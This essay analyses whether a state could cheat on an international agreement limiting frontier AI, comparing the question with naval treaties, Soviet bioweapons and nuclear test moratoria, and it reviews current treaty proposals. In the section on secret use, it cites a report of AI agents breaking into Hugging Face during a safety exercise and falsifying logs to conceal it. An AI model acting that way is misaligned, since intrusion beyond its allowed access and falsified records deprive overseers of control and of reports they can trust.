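A battleship could take more than three years to build, and the Soviet reserve plants needed up to a year's notice to produce biological agents. A company that already has chips serving customers could switch them to training AI faster, perhaps within weeks. That is closer to the timing of the American underground nuclear tests of 1961, which began within two weeks.

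A state without enough data centres would take longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and that the fastest plan for one using a gigawatt of power is 12 months. If an agreement also removed existing chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI. They recognise that this might let a state break out before others could stop it, but hope that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

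The response window depends heavily on what an agreement does with chips. Leaving them in use would keep the compliant state's equipment ready at little cost, much as rocket trials kept the Nevada test site ready during the moratorium. Keeping its staff ready might be harder. If an agreement banned advanced research, the people who knew how to train the largest models would move to other work, and the fate of the readiness programme promised in 1963 suggests that a government would not pay for long to keep them on standby.

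Fast conversion tends to favor the violator, which chooses when to start and can prepare in advance, as the Soviet Union did for its 1961 tests. The compliant state benefits more only if it has more chips to convert and acts quickly once it learns of the breakout.

### Whether a secret lead can be used

Unlike the Soviet biological weapons, an advanced AI system could be useful without anyone else knowing about it. Its owner might use it to find flaws in foreign software, analyse intelligence or do more AI research. This makes it more like code-breaking, which works best when the other side is unaware of it. The Soviet Union's small gain from its biological weapons is therefore only weak evidence that secret AI would also be of little use.

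Secrecy would still limit how the violator could use the system. The violator would have to run it on the same hidden chips it needed for further training, so large-scale use would slow its progress. It also could not openly use the system to deter an attack or demand a concession.

Heavy use would make discovery more likely too. VOA cites a report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in, but people found out anyway. A government running a secret operation would presumably be more careful, but it could not be sure of avoiding discovery.

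### Whether a small lead compounds

Having more battleships did not help Japan build the next one faster. Nuclear tests built on each other, but within two years the Soviet Union still lost its lead in the number of tests conducted since the moratorium. AI could be different because AI systems can help to develop their successors. Scher and colleagues warn that much more powerful systems might follow within months or a few years of the automation of AI research. They cite independent experts whose median dates for that automation range from 2028 to 2033.

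The catch-up model needs only a small change to cover this case. Suppose two states start level, and the violator's capability doubles every d months. If the compliant state responds after h months, the violator is by then 2^(h/d) times as capable. If the compliant state then improves r times as fast as the violator, with r > 1, it draws level after another h/(r − 1) months.

Catching up takes the same time whether states build at a steady rate or their capability compounds, but compounding makes the violator's lead much larger in the meantime. If the violator has a 12-month head start and the compliant state then improves one and a half times as fast, the compliant state catches up 24 months after it begins to respond. When the response begins, the violator is four times as capable if its capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every two months. With a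 64-fold lead, the violator might be able to prevent the compliant state from ever catching up.

So far the United States has not widened its lead over China, and Finke assumes the lead will stay at around seven months. But a violator working in secret would give its rivals much less to copy than American companies now give Chinese ones, so its lead might last longer than today's gap suggests.

### Whether breaking the limit endangers the violator

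The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk show that a banned weapon can harm the country that makes it. But the danger was local, and Soviet leaders could reasonably expect the state to survive it.

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would threaten everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a state that cheated successfully could destroy itself along with its rivals, a risk that building extra cruisers did not carry. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to comply even if it could cheat undetected.

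The shared risk from AI would deter governments from cheating only to the extent that they believed in it. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Leaders might become more worried before signing an agreement, and Finke assumes that they would see the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. But their successors might disagree, or the managers of a secret project might persuade them that it was safe. The governments most tempted to cheat would be those that took the danger least seriously, so the shared risk would do least to restrain them.

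### How current proposals deal with failure

In Scher and colleagues' proposal, monitoring is meant to expose secret violations, but it cannot stop a government that openly expels the inspectors. For open violations, and for states that never joined, the proposal relies first on export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions. After that, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the AI work.

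Disruption would answer Iklé's complaint that merely restoring the old balance is too weak a deterrent. It is easier to imagine against a small state than against the United States or China, which could retaliate. According to the proposal, leaders might also have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine what the response should be once inspectors detect a violation.

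*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what its authors think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Online readers understood the plan to let computing power keep growing while governments held back improvements in algorithms. One reader thought the authors expected the treaty to collapse eventually and intended it to let safety research get ahead first.

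This approach would make progress easier to monitor, since data centres are more visible than ideas, but it would leave far more chips available for a race if the deal failed. One safeguard would be to make the computing power built under the deal easy to destroy if the deal collapsed. Both sides would have to destroy theirs before either could use the chips for training. This could backfire, because destroying only the declared chips would favour a state that had hidden others.

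Another reader raised the possibility that researchers might find an extremely efficient algorithm. If both governments knew about it, either could run many advanced systems without the other noticing, and destroying chips might not solve this problem.

Finke focuses on lawful withdrawal. He recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years, with a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Since the fastest such construction so far took about four months, a member that gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready.

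A notice period also warns the states that want to stay in an agreement. Japan gave two years' notice, though even that much is of little use to a government that doesn't act on it. The Soviet announcement of 1961 gave hardly any warning. Four months' notice might be enough for a country with working chips to prepare a large training run, but probably not for one that first had to build a very large data centre.

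The terms of withdrawal matter as well as the timing. Under the Washington treaty, notice by one state released every party. If an AI agreement released only the state that gave notice, the others would remain bound until their own notice periods ended, giving the first state to leave a head start.

Finke warns that if an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse could use its last months to prepare for faster work, as Japan's designers did with the Yamato class.

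### The case that a cap rewards cheating

People who expect a cheat to win can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran for about 18 years before an insider revealed its scale. An AI violator might need to stay hidden for only one or two years. It could hide chips before the agreement began, keep its best researchers together while its rival's moved to other jobs, and use each new system to speed up work on the next. The compliant state might see only ambiguous signs, such as unexplained power use or missing chips, and would have to decide whether they justified abandoning an agreement it valued. Britain and the United States had much better evidence in 1990 and still protested only in private.

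This argument relies on how long the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret, but doesn't account for how little it gained from the programme. Secrecy would also hamper a hidden AI project, which could not recruit openly or use the country's largest data centres. The slow Western response is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had given up biological weapons after seeing little use for them, whereas both it and China regard AI as a strategic advantage.

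The naval treaties give this view even less support. Japan's hidden tonnage was small compared with the tonnage the United States was allowed to build but did not. Similarly, a state that trained slightly larger models than the rules allowed might gain less than a compliant state could by using its full allowance.

### The case that the state with more chips recovers

The opposite view draws on the naval race after 1936 and the American tests of 1962. The United States responded late both times, but its industry and laboratories let it overtake the state that had moved first. The United States could respond faster in AI because its chips would already be installed, and it has far more of them than China. Even 100,000 hidden chips would be only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten say exist worldwide. A cheat might lead for some months, but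 the larger country would then overtake it, as the leader does in Gan's main example.

That argument leaves out what a state can do before its rival recovers. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor while most of the ships that Congress had authorised in 1940 were still unfinished. The argument also assumes that the compliant state will decide to respond. If the chips are ready, that decision could be the slowest step. Kennedy took about three months to decide to prepare atmospheric tests, and Congress waited 16 months after the naval limits lapsed to authorise a larger fleet. If an AI lead could become decisive within a year, a three-month delay would use up a quarter of the time available, and a 16-month delay would be too long.

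The American advantage in chips may not last either. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. According to TVN24, Trump has suggested that selling advanced chips abroad helped other countries catch up. Gan's result also changes if the weaker country can do a few times as much research of its own as the main example assumes.

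The United States could also break a limit on AI, though people who hold either view usually assume China would be the one to cheat. In all three historical cases, the state that moved first had less industrial capacity than the United States. The cases therefore don't show what would happen if the strongest state broke out first and its rivals had to catch up with fewer resources.
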